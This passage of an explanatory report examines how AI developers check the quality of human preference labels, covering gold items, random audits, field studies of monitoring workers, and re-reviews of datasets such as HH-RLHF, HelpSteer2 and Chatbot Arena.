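|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
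| Same pair with an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking gold items separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. With seven pairs per person, the gaps are about 0.8 and 0.5 of a pair. Even if half the participants in each condition had passed, the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points.

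Some careful readers may also have failed the instructed items, because the added sentence appeared inside the user's prompt. In one pair, it told participants to select an answer that recommended posting hurtful comments about a former partner over one that advised against revenge. Someone who took the sentence for part of the user's request would have picked the safer answer, as the task required, and failed the check.

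Liu and colleagues suggest that realistic gold items may also encourage care, but the experiment doesn't test this. It compares people who passed with people who failed, and the people who passed may have been more careful from the start. To find out whether gold items increase effort, researchers would have to randomly assign some raters to work without them and compare the average accuracy of everyone in each group.

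### What easy items cannot test

Easy gold items test attention but not the ability to spot a persuasive error. The usual selection methods make this worse by removing the items most likely to fool careful people.

In the earlier example, a tenth of the items contained an invented statistic that fooled 70% of careful raters. If those raters are wrong on 5% of the other items, their overall error rate is 11.5%, and about three fifths of the errors come from the invented statistics. The same raters could easily score 99% on a gold set made only of obvious comparisons.

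Some items with persuasive errors may enter the gold set with the wrong answer in the key. Most raters in a pilot round might prefer an answer with an invented statistic, and so might a reward model trained on similar raters' labels. A rater who looked up the statistic would then fail the check, lose the bonus and receive feedback explaining why the false answer was better. The expert who reviews the key therefore needs as much time as a deep audit allows.

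The difficulty of gold items also affects how raters spend their time. If an obvious comparison takes 20 seconds and a hard one takes five minutes, a rater who spends 20 seconds on every item can still pass all the gold items if they are easy. Bonuses based on easy gold items therefore reward only the care needed to pass them.

### Planting subtle flaws

A developer can make a hard item whose correct label is certain by taking an answer that an expert has confirmed and changing one detail, such as a drug dose, a quotation or the way a program handles an empty input. The rater then has to find an error that the developer already knows about.

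Crowdsourcing companies have long used generated gold items. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, 2011) describes how to create them automatically by taking data with known answers and introducing the kinds of errors that workers tend to miss. These items gave workers targeted feedback and helped prevent common forms of cheating. Oleson and colleagues found that the method reduced the manual work of managing crowdworkers and improved the results.

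Preference labels need more care because each item has two answers. If the developer pairs the original answer with the altered copy, the correct label is certain, but the pair looks odd because the answers differ in only one detail. Pairing the altered answer with a sound answer from another model looks more natural, but the correct label then depends on whether the flaw outweighs all the other differences between the answers. An invented dose clearly would, but a slightly wrong date might not. A second expert should judge the finished pair without knowing where the flaw is, and confirm that the other model's answer has no serious error.

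The set also needs control items in which the suspicious-looking detail is true. Without them, a rater who rejects every answer containing a statistic will seem good at spotting invented statistics.

Planted flaws are more useful for testing the rating process than for deciding individual raters' pay. If most careful raters miss a flaw, as they do with the invented statistics, a bonus for spotting it would favour people who guess. Those raters need more time, a search tool or different instructions. The developer can pay bonuses on flaws that trusted raters usually catch within the normal time limit, and keep the harder ones for measurement.

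For measuring how often raters catch flaws, the number of different flaws matters as much as the number of judgements. Showing 40 flawed items to 25 raters each gives 1,000 judgements, but some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the overall catch rate still depends on which 40 the developer wrote. The catch rate for planted flaws also doesn't measure how often similar flaws occur in real answers, and it doesn't cover kinds of error that the developer didn't think to plant.

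Deep audits can supply more natural gold items because their pairs come from live work. When an auditor overturns a label for a checkable reason, such as a source that doesn't exist, the pair can become a gold item with an error that has already misled at least one rater. The 865-label audit would supply about 87 candidates. Some will be too debatable to use, but the rest take almost no extra work to produce.

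### Keeping the gold set fresh

If a developer keeps reusing a small gold set, raters may learn to recognise the items, and their labels for those items then reveal little about how they treat ordinary ones. The main defence is to retire each gold item after a limited number of uses and replace it with a new one from live work. This keeps the gold set similar in subject, length and style to what raters currently see, even when the model that writes the answers changes.

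Developers can check whether this is working by comparing raters' accuracy on new gold items with their accuracy on older ones of similar difficulty. If raters get 98% of the old items right but only 88% of the new ones, the score on the old items probably overstates their accuracy.

A larger gold set takes more expert time. In the 100,000-label project, limiting each item to ten uses would require more than 500 items, or about 790 hours if two experts judge each one. That is still less than a fifth of the time deep audits would need to deter guessing at the same bonus. The advantage of random audits is that nobody can recognise the selected items during the work, because the draw can take place after the rater submits the label.

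### Raters who use language models

A rater can also pass gold items by asking a language model for the answer. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on projects to improve OpenAI's models. Some of these projects employ more than ten thousand people. Two of the contractors said companies had dismissed people for using AI, and one admitted using it. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, told Cox that it bans language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them to complete a task.

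These accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Gold items can catch that behaviour if the contractor doesn't recognise them.

Researchers who collect written answers have had the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers from language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies. These figures count researchers who had noticed at least one case, so they don't measure the share of answers that came from models.

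A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found text that a person probably hadn't written in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies. The exception was Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the figure was about 16% of 400 responses, though the researchers thought simple scripts were a likelier cause there than chatbots. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers can't inspect. The participants also all had high approval ratings. The study covered surveys rather than preference labels, and a person who copies a chatbot's choice between two answers leaves no text to detect.

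Standard quality checks offer little protection against model-written answers. When the researchers ran chatbots on the survey, the chatbots scored better than people on nearly all the quality measures. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of such checks. Even so, Velutharambath and colleagues found that among researchers who had seen model-written answers and taken precautions, 61% had relied on attention checks.

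*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a project in which people labelled posts about well-being. The researchers banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied the text. They also put three instructed items in every batch of 30 and excluded anyone who failed two of them. They acknowledge that no set of rules can fully rule out AI use.

Gold items for preference labels are usually ones on which a reward model is nearly certain, and these are the items a chatbot is most likely to get right. This makes it harder to catch raters who copy a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot matches the expert on 99% of gold items but only 72% of ordinary ones, a rater who copies it will have an almost perfect gold score, and the developer will pay human wages for a chatbot's labels.

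The developer could look for gold items that current chatbots get wrong and trusted raters get right. Good candidates are pairs on which an auditor has overruled both the label and a model judge. A few such items would expose a rater who always copies a chatbot's answers, but the developer will have to replace them as models improve. They will also become harder to find, especially in subjects where models already outperform the raters.

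Another approach is to look for information in a rater's labels that a model could not have supplied. Zhang and colleagues propose first grouping items on which the developer's own model gave the same answer. Within a group, a rater gains a point for agreeing with another rater on the same item and loses a point if their answer matches the other rater's answer on a different item.

Suppose the model picked the first answer on every item in a group, and careful raters all agree with it on 75% of the items and all disagree on the rest. Two careful raters always match on the same item and match 62.5% of the time on different items, so their average score, the difference between these rates, is 0.375. A rater who copies the model always picks the first answer, so they match a careful rater 75% of the time in both comparisons and score zero.

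Zhang and colleagues tested the method's assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. The results supported using the method against raters who copy the model or answer at random on some items and work honestly on the rest. The results did not support the stronger assumptions needed to catch every form of cheating, such as when a rater forms an opinion, looks at the model's answer and then decides which to report. The researchers conclude that, for those cases, the developer may need to check a substantial number of answers against the truth.

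## Field studies of people whose work is randomly re-checked

Incentive theory predicts that raters will take more care when their work is more likely to be checked, but it can't show how many real workers do. The best evidence comes from other jobs in which someone re-checks a random share of the work, such as raising money by telephone, measuring factory pollution and screening cervical smears.

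### Call-backs at a fundraising company

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. Callers earned more when they recorded more pledges, so they had an incentive to record false ones. To discourage this, the company called some of the supposed donors to confirm. The researchers varied the rate of checking and observed how the number of false pledges changed.

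Many of the callers cheated more when checks became rarer, as the theory predicts, but many others did not respond to the checking rate at all. Those who took advantage of weaker checks tended to think the company treated them unfairly, which helped to explain the difference.

The deterrence condition assumes that every rater will guess as soon as guessing benefits them. If raters are as mixed as these callers, ending the audits would do less damage than this assumption implies. Suppose a third of the raters began to guess on every item and the rest stayed fully attentive. At clarity 0.9, agreement with an expert would fall from 95% to 80%, compared with 50% if everyone guessed. Audits would also improve only the labels of raters who respond to them, and the developer doesn't know in advance who those are.

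Honesty may restrain raters less than it restrained the callers, because a false pledge is a deliberate lie, while a careless label is a milder fault that a tired rater may hardly notice. Checks on labels are also less convincing, because a single disagreement with an expert doesn't prove carelessness, whereas one telephone call exposes a false pledge.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit yearly readings from a certified auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. These auditors correspond to raters because someone else re-checks their routine work. A back-check corresponds to a deep audit. An independent engineering college measures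 the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks.

Under the existing system, auditors reported only 7% of airborne particulate readings above the legal limit, while back-checks of the same plants found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings they reported.

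The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system. Across all pollutants, auditors of the other plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The reduction was still 19 points after the researchers reweighted the data to account for the roughly 30% of plants that filed no report in a given year.

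The reform had four parts, and every plant in the treatment group received all of them, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Other comparisons offer some weaker evidence about the individual parts.

| Part of the reform | What changed | Evidence about its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants could no longer choose their auditor | None |
| Central pay | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | None, though extra income alone is an unlikely explanation |
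| Back-checks | Colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced | Tentative |
| Accuracy pay, from the second year | The fee became 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy | Suggestive, from a change over time |

The evidence on accuracy pay comes from its timing. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Since auditors had been under-reporting, the higher readings were probably more accurate. But anything else that changed for the treatment plants at the start of that year could also have caused the jump.

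Near the end of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues had colleges back-check some plants outside the reform, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked in this way became more accurate at such plants, but not at treatment plants, where they already knew about the checks. This fits the idea that expecting a check changes behaviour, though firms were not randomly assigned to the unexpected back-checks.

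The bonus was too small to explain the improvement by itself. The researchers estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant to do the work properly, but the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. Auditors also reported more pollution in the first year, when no payment depended on accuracy and there was no stated penalty for a bad back-check. They may have feared that the regulator would withdraw their certificates or that they would lose later assignments. Similarly, the prospect of continued work may produce much of the benefit for a developer, if raters value the work and believe that the audits affect who keeps it.

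Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the treatment group than at one in the control group, so a better choice of firms can't explain the result. A rater's good record on audited work is therefore weak evidence about their work on a labelling project where they expect no audits.

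The size of the effect is harder to transfer to preference labeling. Gujarat auditors were paid by clients who wanted a particular answer, and the reform removed that pressure at the same time as it added checks. Raters usually have no such client, only an interest in finishing quickly. The checking was also intensive. Auditing 20% of 100,000 preference labels at 45 minutes each would take 15,000 expert hours.

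The more honest reports also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to clean up.

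### Paying online raters to think about each other

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, studied people much more like preference raters. They hired workers in an online labour market for a content-analysis task and compared social and financial incentives. Accuracy improved most when the scheme asked workers to think about how their peers would respond and tied payment to the answer. The other schemes generally had weak effects. Workers did better than chance overall, but the results varied considerably with the difficulty of the task.

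These schemes may have helped because predicting other people's answers requires some attention to the question. They also don't need an expert. But when most careful raters make the same error, such as trusting an invented statistic, paying raters to predict their peers' answers rewards that error.

Workers in India performed significantly worse than workers in the United States, whichever incentive they received. The study doesn't establish why, though familiarity with the material may be part of the reason. A developer can't assume that a payment scheme will make up for differences in what raters know. The study also compared kinds of incentive rather than frequencies of checking, so it doesn't estimate how often work must be audited for raters to be careful.

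### Does checking make willing workers try less?

A worker who would have been careful anyway may take a check as an insult and do only the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in a two-player laboratory game (*The Hidden Costs of Control*, 2006). One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give some of them to the other, the principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent chose how many to give, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free.

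When the principal could require at least 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if the principal left them free and about 12 if the principal imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. At 20, the difference nearly disappeared because the requirement itself made up for most of the lost goodwill. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

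Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the low and medium versions of the game four times, with 476 participants, and mostly found small hidden costs. In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (2008), Dickinson and Villeval gave people a real task and varied how intensively the principal monitored them. Monitoring generally increased effort. There was some evidence that monitoring above a certain intensity displaced willing effort, and a personal link between worker and principal was important to this effect.

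A random audit of labels differs from Falk and Kosfeld's game in ways that should make resentment less likely. In the game, one person decided whether to impose a minimum on another, whereas in the audit a computer picks items from everyone's work at the same announced rate. Most raters also never meet the developer. The field studies fit this reading, since some callers cheated more under weaker checks and the Gujarat auditors became more accurate under stronger ones.

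Neither field study measured voluntary help, which resentment would probably reduce first. Raters can report a broken prompt, point out that both answers are dangerous, or ask about an unclear instruction, but an audit of the chosen answer won't show whether they did. Severe penalties for honest disagreements could easily discourage this help, so a developer who introduces audits should also track how often raters offer it.

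### Finding missed cases in cervical smears

Besides deterring poor work, re-checking can find errors, and medical laboratories have studied how well random checks do this. A screener examines a smear of cells from the cervix under a microscope and decides whether any are abnormal. In the United States, a qualified reviewer must re-examine at least 10% of the smears that screeners judge negative. The sample must include both randomly selected cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk.

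Amaral, Santos and colleagues (2003), in *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade*, tested this kind of check at a Brazilian university laboratory on 2,750 cervical smears that routine screening had judged negative. One senior technician looked at every slide for a timed minute, and another reviewed a random tenth. Two specialist doctors then examined all the slides separately, and a third joined them to settle the diagnosis when they disagreed.

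The doctors found 84 abnormal smears, about 3% of the total. The random review covered 261 slides, of which 12 were abnormal, and its technician recognised six of those, or 7% of all 84 missed cases. The one-minute look caught 62, or 74%, including all six high-grade abnormalities, the most serious kind in the sample. The random review found one of those six, because the other five were not among its 261 slides.

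The share of errors that a random check catches is roughly the audit rate multiplied by the share of errors the auditor recognises. Even a perfect reviewer who checked 10% of the slides would find, on average, only about eight of the 84 errors. The same sample was more useful for estimating the error rate. Six confirmed cases in 261 slides give an estimate of 2.3%, with a 95% interval from just under 1% to just under 5%, which includes the true rate.

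Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review, and clinical risk criteria*, compared three checks on 6,135 smears over a year. The first was a quick look before routine screening instead of after it, the second was a 10% random review, and the third was a targeted audit of negative smears from patients with clinical risk factors.

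| Check | Missed cases found | Time, with random review as 1 | Cases found per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of a random 10% of negative smears | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Review of negative smears from higher-risk patients | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| Quick look at every smear | 132 | 2 | 66 |

Routine screening alone found 71% of abnormal smears, and adding the quick look raised this to 92%. Neither of the other checks made a significant difference. Targeting patients with chosen risk factors found more than twice as many cases per hour as random selection, but it still missed most cases because many abnormal smears came from patients without those risk factors.

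A third Brazilian comparison is less favourable to the quick look. In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (2008), Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues found 77 abnormal smears by taking a quick look at 3,067 negatives (2.5%), and 22 by fully reviewing 370 of them (5.9%). If the 370 slides were typical, the quick look missed more than half of what a full review would have found. The researchers still preferred the quick look for reducing missed cases because it found more of them in total. The one-minute reading took 1.5 to 4.25 minutes per slide, including the time to change slides and record results.

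Wales chose the quick look for its national programme. According to *Technological advances*, a review of that programme, all Welsh laboratories were already re-screening every negative or inadequate slide when the programme began in 1999. At least two of them mixed known positive slides into the reviewers' work to test whether reviewers noticed them. This is the same precaution as planting wrong labels among the items an expert auditor checks.

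### A second quick look at preference labels

A quick second look works for smears because many missed cases are lapses. The abnormal cells are on the slide, and another trained screener can spot them in a minute. Many wrong preference labels are lapses too, but others come from errors that even a careful rater would not notice in a minute, such as an invented quotation.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and that half of these errors are lapses while the other half take a long check to find. A one-minute second look at every label takes about 1,670 hours. If it catches 74% of the lapses and none of the other errors, it will find 3,700 wrong labels and miss 6,300, including all 5,000 that need a long check. In the same time, random deep audits would cover about 2,200 labels and find about 220 errors. The audits would fix far fewer labels, but around half of the errors they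 found would be ones that need a long check, so the developer would learn that such errors exist and roughly how common they are.

That comparison depends on every item having a right answer. In Amaral and colleagues' study, the quick look wrongly flagged only 1.4% of normal slides. Preference labels would produce many more false alarms, because careful raters often disagree. At clarity 0.44, a second careful rater disagrees with the first on 28% of items, so a second look at the whole dataset would flag about 28,000 labels without showing which are wrong. Quick re-rating is therefore most useful on clear comparisons, or when the second rater flags only errors they can point to.

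The smear studies offer almost no evidence about deterrence. Utagawa and colleagues mention an assumption that the 10% review keeps screeners attentive during monotonous work, and Amaral and colleagues suggest that reviewing every slide might do the same. Neither study compared screeners who expected a review with screeners who did not.

### No randomized audit rate for preference raters

No published study appears to have randomized the audit rate for people who give preference labels. The Prolific experiment with gold items studied a similar subject, but all its participants faced the same number of checks. Among the field studies here, only the call centre deliberately varied how often workers faced a check. Its results support the view that random checks deter some people, but a developer can't use them to determine whether a 2% audit rate would work as well as a 10% rate.

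A large project could afford to run the missing experiment. A developer could tell one randomly chosen group of raters that experts will audit 5.6% of their labels and that each match earns $20, and give another group the same average pay without audits. To compare the groups' attention, the developer would mix the same unannounced gold items into both groups' work, much as Duflo and colleagues back-checked ordinary plants without warning. Announcing the gold items would give the unaudited group a reason to be careful too.

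If audits raise the attentive share from 80% to 90%, accuracy on clear gold items will rise from 90% to 95%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 430 gold answers per group if the answers are independent. With ten gold items per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between one rater's errors, it takes about 820 answers per group, from 82 raters. At 200 labels per rater, the audits would need about 690 expert hours, close to the number needed to estimate the whole dataset's error rate to within 2 points. To learn whether audits also reduce persuasive errors, the developer would need to plant some of those too and give raters enough time to find them.

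## What re-reviews of real preference datasets found

Researchers and companies that re-judged real preference data have rejected between about 5% and 50% of the original judgements. Much of that range reflects differences in how they chose the items and who judged them, so an average would mean very little.

### Random and flagged items in HH-RLHF

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The dataset has 160,800 training comparisons and 8,552 test comparisons, covering helpfulness and harmlessness. The judges were language models, not people.

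The audit had two stages. First, a small model estimated how likely the human's choice was in each comparison. It then repeated the estimate 15 times, each time after seeing one other labelled comparison with a similar prompt. The researchers flagged the roughly 5% of comparisons whose estimates changed in the most unusual way. Some of these choices looked normal alone but implausible next to similar examples. Others looked implausible from the start, and the examples made them only somewhat more plausible.

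In the second stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro arbitrated by comparing each flagged item with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Its instructions were to report an error only if a label was objectively wrong. In one error it confirmed, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving. The label ranks an answer that suggests trying to drive first as a test above one that recommends a bus or an Uber.

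Song and colleagues also put randomly chosen items through the second stage. In the test set, Gemini found problems in 18.4% of the random items and 31.5% of the flagged ones.

Only the random sample can be used to estimate the error rate of the whole test set. If Gemini's verdicts are right, that rate is about 18%, plus or minus about 3.6 percentage points, which implies about 1,570 faulty labels. Checking the flagged sample finds errors faster, at about 32 per 100 checks instead of 18. But the 450 flagged items contained only about 141 faulty labels, so correcting only those would leave more than 90% of the estimated errors.

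The training set shows the same pattern. Gemini faulted 32.4% of nearly 8,500 flagged items and 14.9% of 1,490 random ones. It faulted 19.7% of the items in a second random draw of 350. Two draws from the same data would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so the measured rate may depend on details of the procedure.

This kind of audit is attractive mainly because it is fast. The 8,500 arbitrations took 14 minutes, whereas deep audits of the same items, at 45 minutes each, would take about 6,400 expert hours.

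### How far to trust the arbitrators

To check Gemini's verdicts, Song and colleagues gave the flagged test pairs to two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three agreed on 60–68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%.

The judges' agreement with each other is not much better than chance. Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4% of the pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. If each had picked pairs at random at its own rate, any two of them would have agreed 53–57% of the time.

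The researchers think the models differ mainly in how readily they call a label wrong, but Claude and Gemini must also often have objected to different pairs. If readiness were the only difference, Gemini would have rejected every pair that Claude rejected, and the two would have agreed on about 87% of pairs. They agreed on far fewer.

As the sole judge, Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set, counting both flagged items and their neighbours. At least two models confirmed 118 of them, and all three confirmed only 38. If requiring all three to agree reduced the random sample's errors by the same factor, the estimated error rate would fall from 18.4% to under 4%. That figure is illustrative, since the three-model check covered only flagged pairs, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the judge.

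The set-up may also have raised the rate. It showed the arbitrator which answer the original rater had chosen, and always paired the item with a neighbour selected for contradicting it. The arbitrator's guidelines ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, which may not match the instructions the original raters followed. Nobody measured how often Gemini wrongly rejects a sound HH-RLHF label. If it rejected 10% of sound labels and caught 80% of bad ones, correcting for auditor error would lower the rate from 18.4% to 12%.

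Some evidence supports the verdicts. Song and colleagues asked three models which answer was better, without involving the arbitrators. The models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the whole test set, 73–83% of the errors Gemini had confirmed, and 87–95% of the unanimous ones. But they also disagreed with the label on 53–61% of the flagged items Gemini had cleared. Models trained in similar ways can share mistaken preferences, so their agreement can't replace a check by people.

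### HelpSteer2's top-rated answers

The same researchers audited HelpSteer2, a public Nvidia dataset in which people grade single answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They started with the 8,433 answers with the top grade and flagged those that, when used as examples, made the model worse at predicting other top-rated answers. For each flagged answer, they looked for a similar answer to a similar prompt that had been graded 0 or 1. They then used Gemini to check whether the two answers had received opposite grades despite being equivalent, for example because only one rater had penalized a flaw they shared.

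The re-review confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs (25.7%) and in 4 of 70 randomly chosen unflagged pairs (5.7%). In one contradiction, a top-rated answer recommended several articles on road-reporting systems that the researchers could not verify, while a similar answer full of unverifiable statistics had received a 1.

The 5.7% error rate comes from random pairs drawn only from top-rated HelpSteer2 answers that had a low-rated near-twin and that the first stage had not flagged. It should not be read as the error rate of the whole dataset. Even for that group, four errors in 70 checks give an exact 95% interval from 1.6% to 14%.

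### What the repairs changed

Song and colleagues then trained a small model on several versions of HH-RLHF, using a method that trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. One version was the original. In another, they reversed 2,890 labels that Gemini had found to be backwards and deleted 974 pairs in which it had found fault with both labels. For a third, they skipped the arbitrator and deleted almost everything the first stage had flagged.

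| Training data | Accuracy on the 8,535 usable test pairs | Accuracy on 142 test pairs with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.0% |
| Repaired | 68.96% | 70.4% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, apart from rare prompts | 68.79% | 72.5% |

The best overall gain is half a percentage point, or about 44 more test pairs. The 3.5-point gain in the last column is five pairs. An earlier run on the repaired data, with an older version of the training software, reached only 68.55% overall, so much of the difference could be luck.

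A better-controlled comparison started every run from the same checkpoint late in training and continued with five random seeds for each version of the data. On the 142 corrected pairs, every run trained on the repaired labels scored higher than every run trained on the original labels, by 3.6 points on average, but accuracy on the whole corrected test set rose by only 0.15 points. Repairing labels therefore seems to help on the kinds of comparison that the repairs affect and to do little elsewhere.

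A small effect is to be expected, because the repairs affected only about 2.4% of the training pairs, while an estimated 15–20% of labels were faulty, based on the random samples. Accuracy also responds only weakly to label errors, as in Wu's experiments.

The training runs also provide a check on the audit. After nearly a full pass through the original data, the model still preferred the rejected answer on 59% of the comparisons that Gemini had flagged as wrong, compared with 29% of a clean sample. The flagged labels clearly conflict with the pattern in the rest of the dataset. This conflict is strong evidence of an error when the label rewards drunk driving, but a sincere minority opinion would produce it too.

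### People who re-judged Chatbot Arena votes

An older and much smaller study used human reviewers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested votes from the public site of the same name, where visitors write the prompts and the models are anonymous. The researchers randomly drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged them again without knowing which model had written which answer, and checked facts with a search engine, taking 3–5 minutes per battle on average.

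| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Visitors agreed with expert 1 | Visitors agreed with expert 2 | The experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no correct answer. They estimate the remaining gap between visitors and experts at 5–10 points and attribute it mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

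The gap varies more than that summary suggests. It is about 14 points in the first match-up and only 1 point in the second, where one expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the other expert. The attentive-share formula implies that visitors judged 64% of battles carefully in the first match-up and 97% in the second. The same public is unlikely to have been that much more careful with one opponent than with the other, and with so few battles, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more.

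The match-ups were also lopsided. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82–89% of battles, and the visitors preferred it in 76–81%. Ignoring ties, two groups choosing independently at those rates would agree on 67–75% of battles. The visitors and experts actually agreed on 73–83%.

Visitors could not see the models' names, so their votes are still useful for ranking models on a leaderboard. But the votes are much weaker evidence of which answer was better in a particular battle, and a reward model learns from particular battles.

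Another complication is that the visitor wrote the prompt. Someone who asks for a quick recipe may know why the shorter answer suits them, while a graduate student reading the exchange later can only guess. Experts are better at checking facts, but the visitor is arguably the better judge of matters of taste.

Surge AI was far more critical in an undated post. It reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it benefits if they lose confidence in free votes from the public. It does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how long the reviewers spent. It also claims, without measurements, that visitors skim for two seconds before voting.

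The 52% is not directly comparable with Chiang and colleagues' figures. Visitors could vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). If Surge AI's reviewers used all four options, they could disagree with a vote without thinking the other answer was better.

The examples in the post are more persuasive than its headline figure of 52%. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the vote was wrong regardless of the visitor's preferences. A separate count of errors like this one, excluding other disagreements, would have been much more useful than the 52% figure.

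### Flaws in answers rated flawless

OpenAI has published one re-review of its own training data, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticize answers, mainly computer programs, and then ran it on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not programs.

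When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor gave answers labeled "flawless" a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

The two groups of answers were different, so the results don't show that the criticisms helped people find four times as many flaws. The 24% comes from a targeted audit of answers that CriticGPT had picked out as suspect. The criticisms may have helped the contractors see real problems, or persuaded them of imaginary ones, since CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed contractors to review the same suspect answers without the criticisms.

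The true flaw rate is probably higher than 6%, because the second contractor did the same kind of task as the first, without help, and would tend to miss the same things.

In the study's main experiment, contractors planted subtle bugs in programs, and other contractors then reviewed the code. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per example. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues blame short reviews first, then gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs. Deep audits need more than time, and even in 2024 an expert working alone was not always the best auditor.

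Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer invented problems than the model alone. An expert who uses a model's criticisms as leads and checks each one may therefore audit better than an expert or a model alone. The expert should probably form an opinion before reading the criticisms, so that the audit also measures what the model missed.

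### Newer comparisons of people and models

More recent work mostly compares human judgements with labels that models helped to produce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a group of reward models, used language models guided by human annotation to relabel comparisons that people had already verified. The new labels matched the original ones on 87% of the items with uncontroversial labels and 77% of the potentially controversial ones, so the disagreement rate was 13% or 23%, depending on the type of item.

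When the models could also look up similar examples, they matched the original labels more often than new human annotators working alone did. But a model that sees earlier labels can learn the habits of the people who gave them, so closer agreement doesn't mean the models were more accurate.

People also re-judged some of the labels in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction in which three language models voted on each comparison. Four annotators judged 50 pairs on which the models had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one. Where the annotators reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the unanimous labels and 57.9% of the split ones. The samples are small, but the disagreement with more than a fifth of the unanimous labels is a reason for caution about the 38 errors on which all three of Song and colleagues' arbitrators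 agreed.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) builds labelling around a targeted audit. A language model labels everything, a reward model trained on those labels flags the ones that fit badly, and people correct mainly those. On HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, this matched a fully human-labelled dataset with 6–7% of the usual human effort. The human labels were treated as correct, so the method can't reveal errors in them.

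### When the majority depends on who is asked

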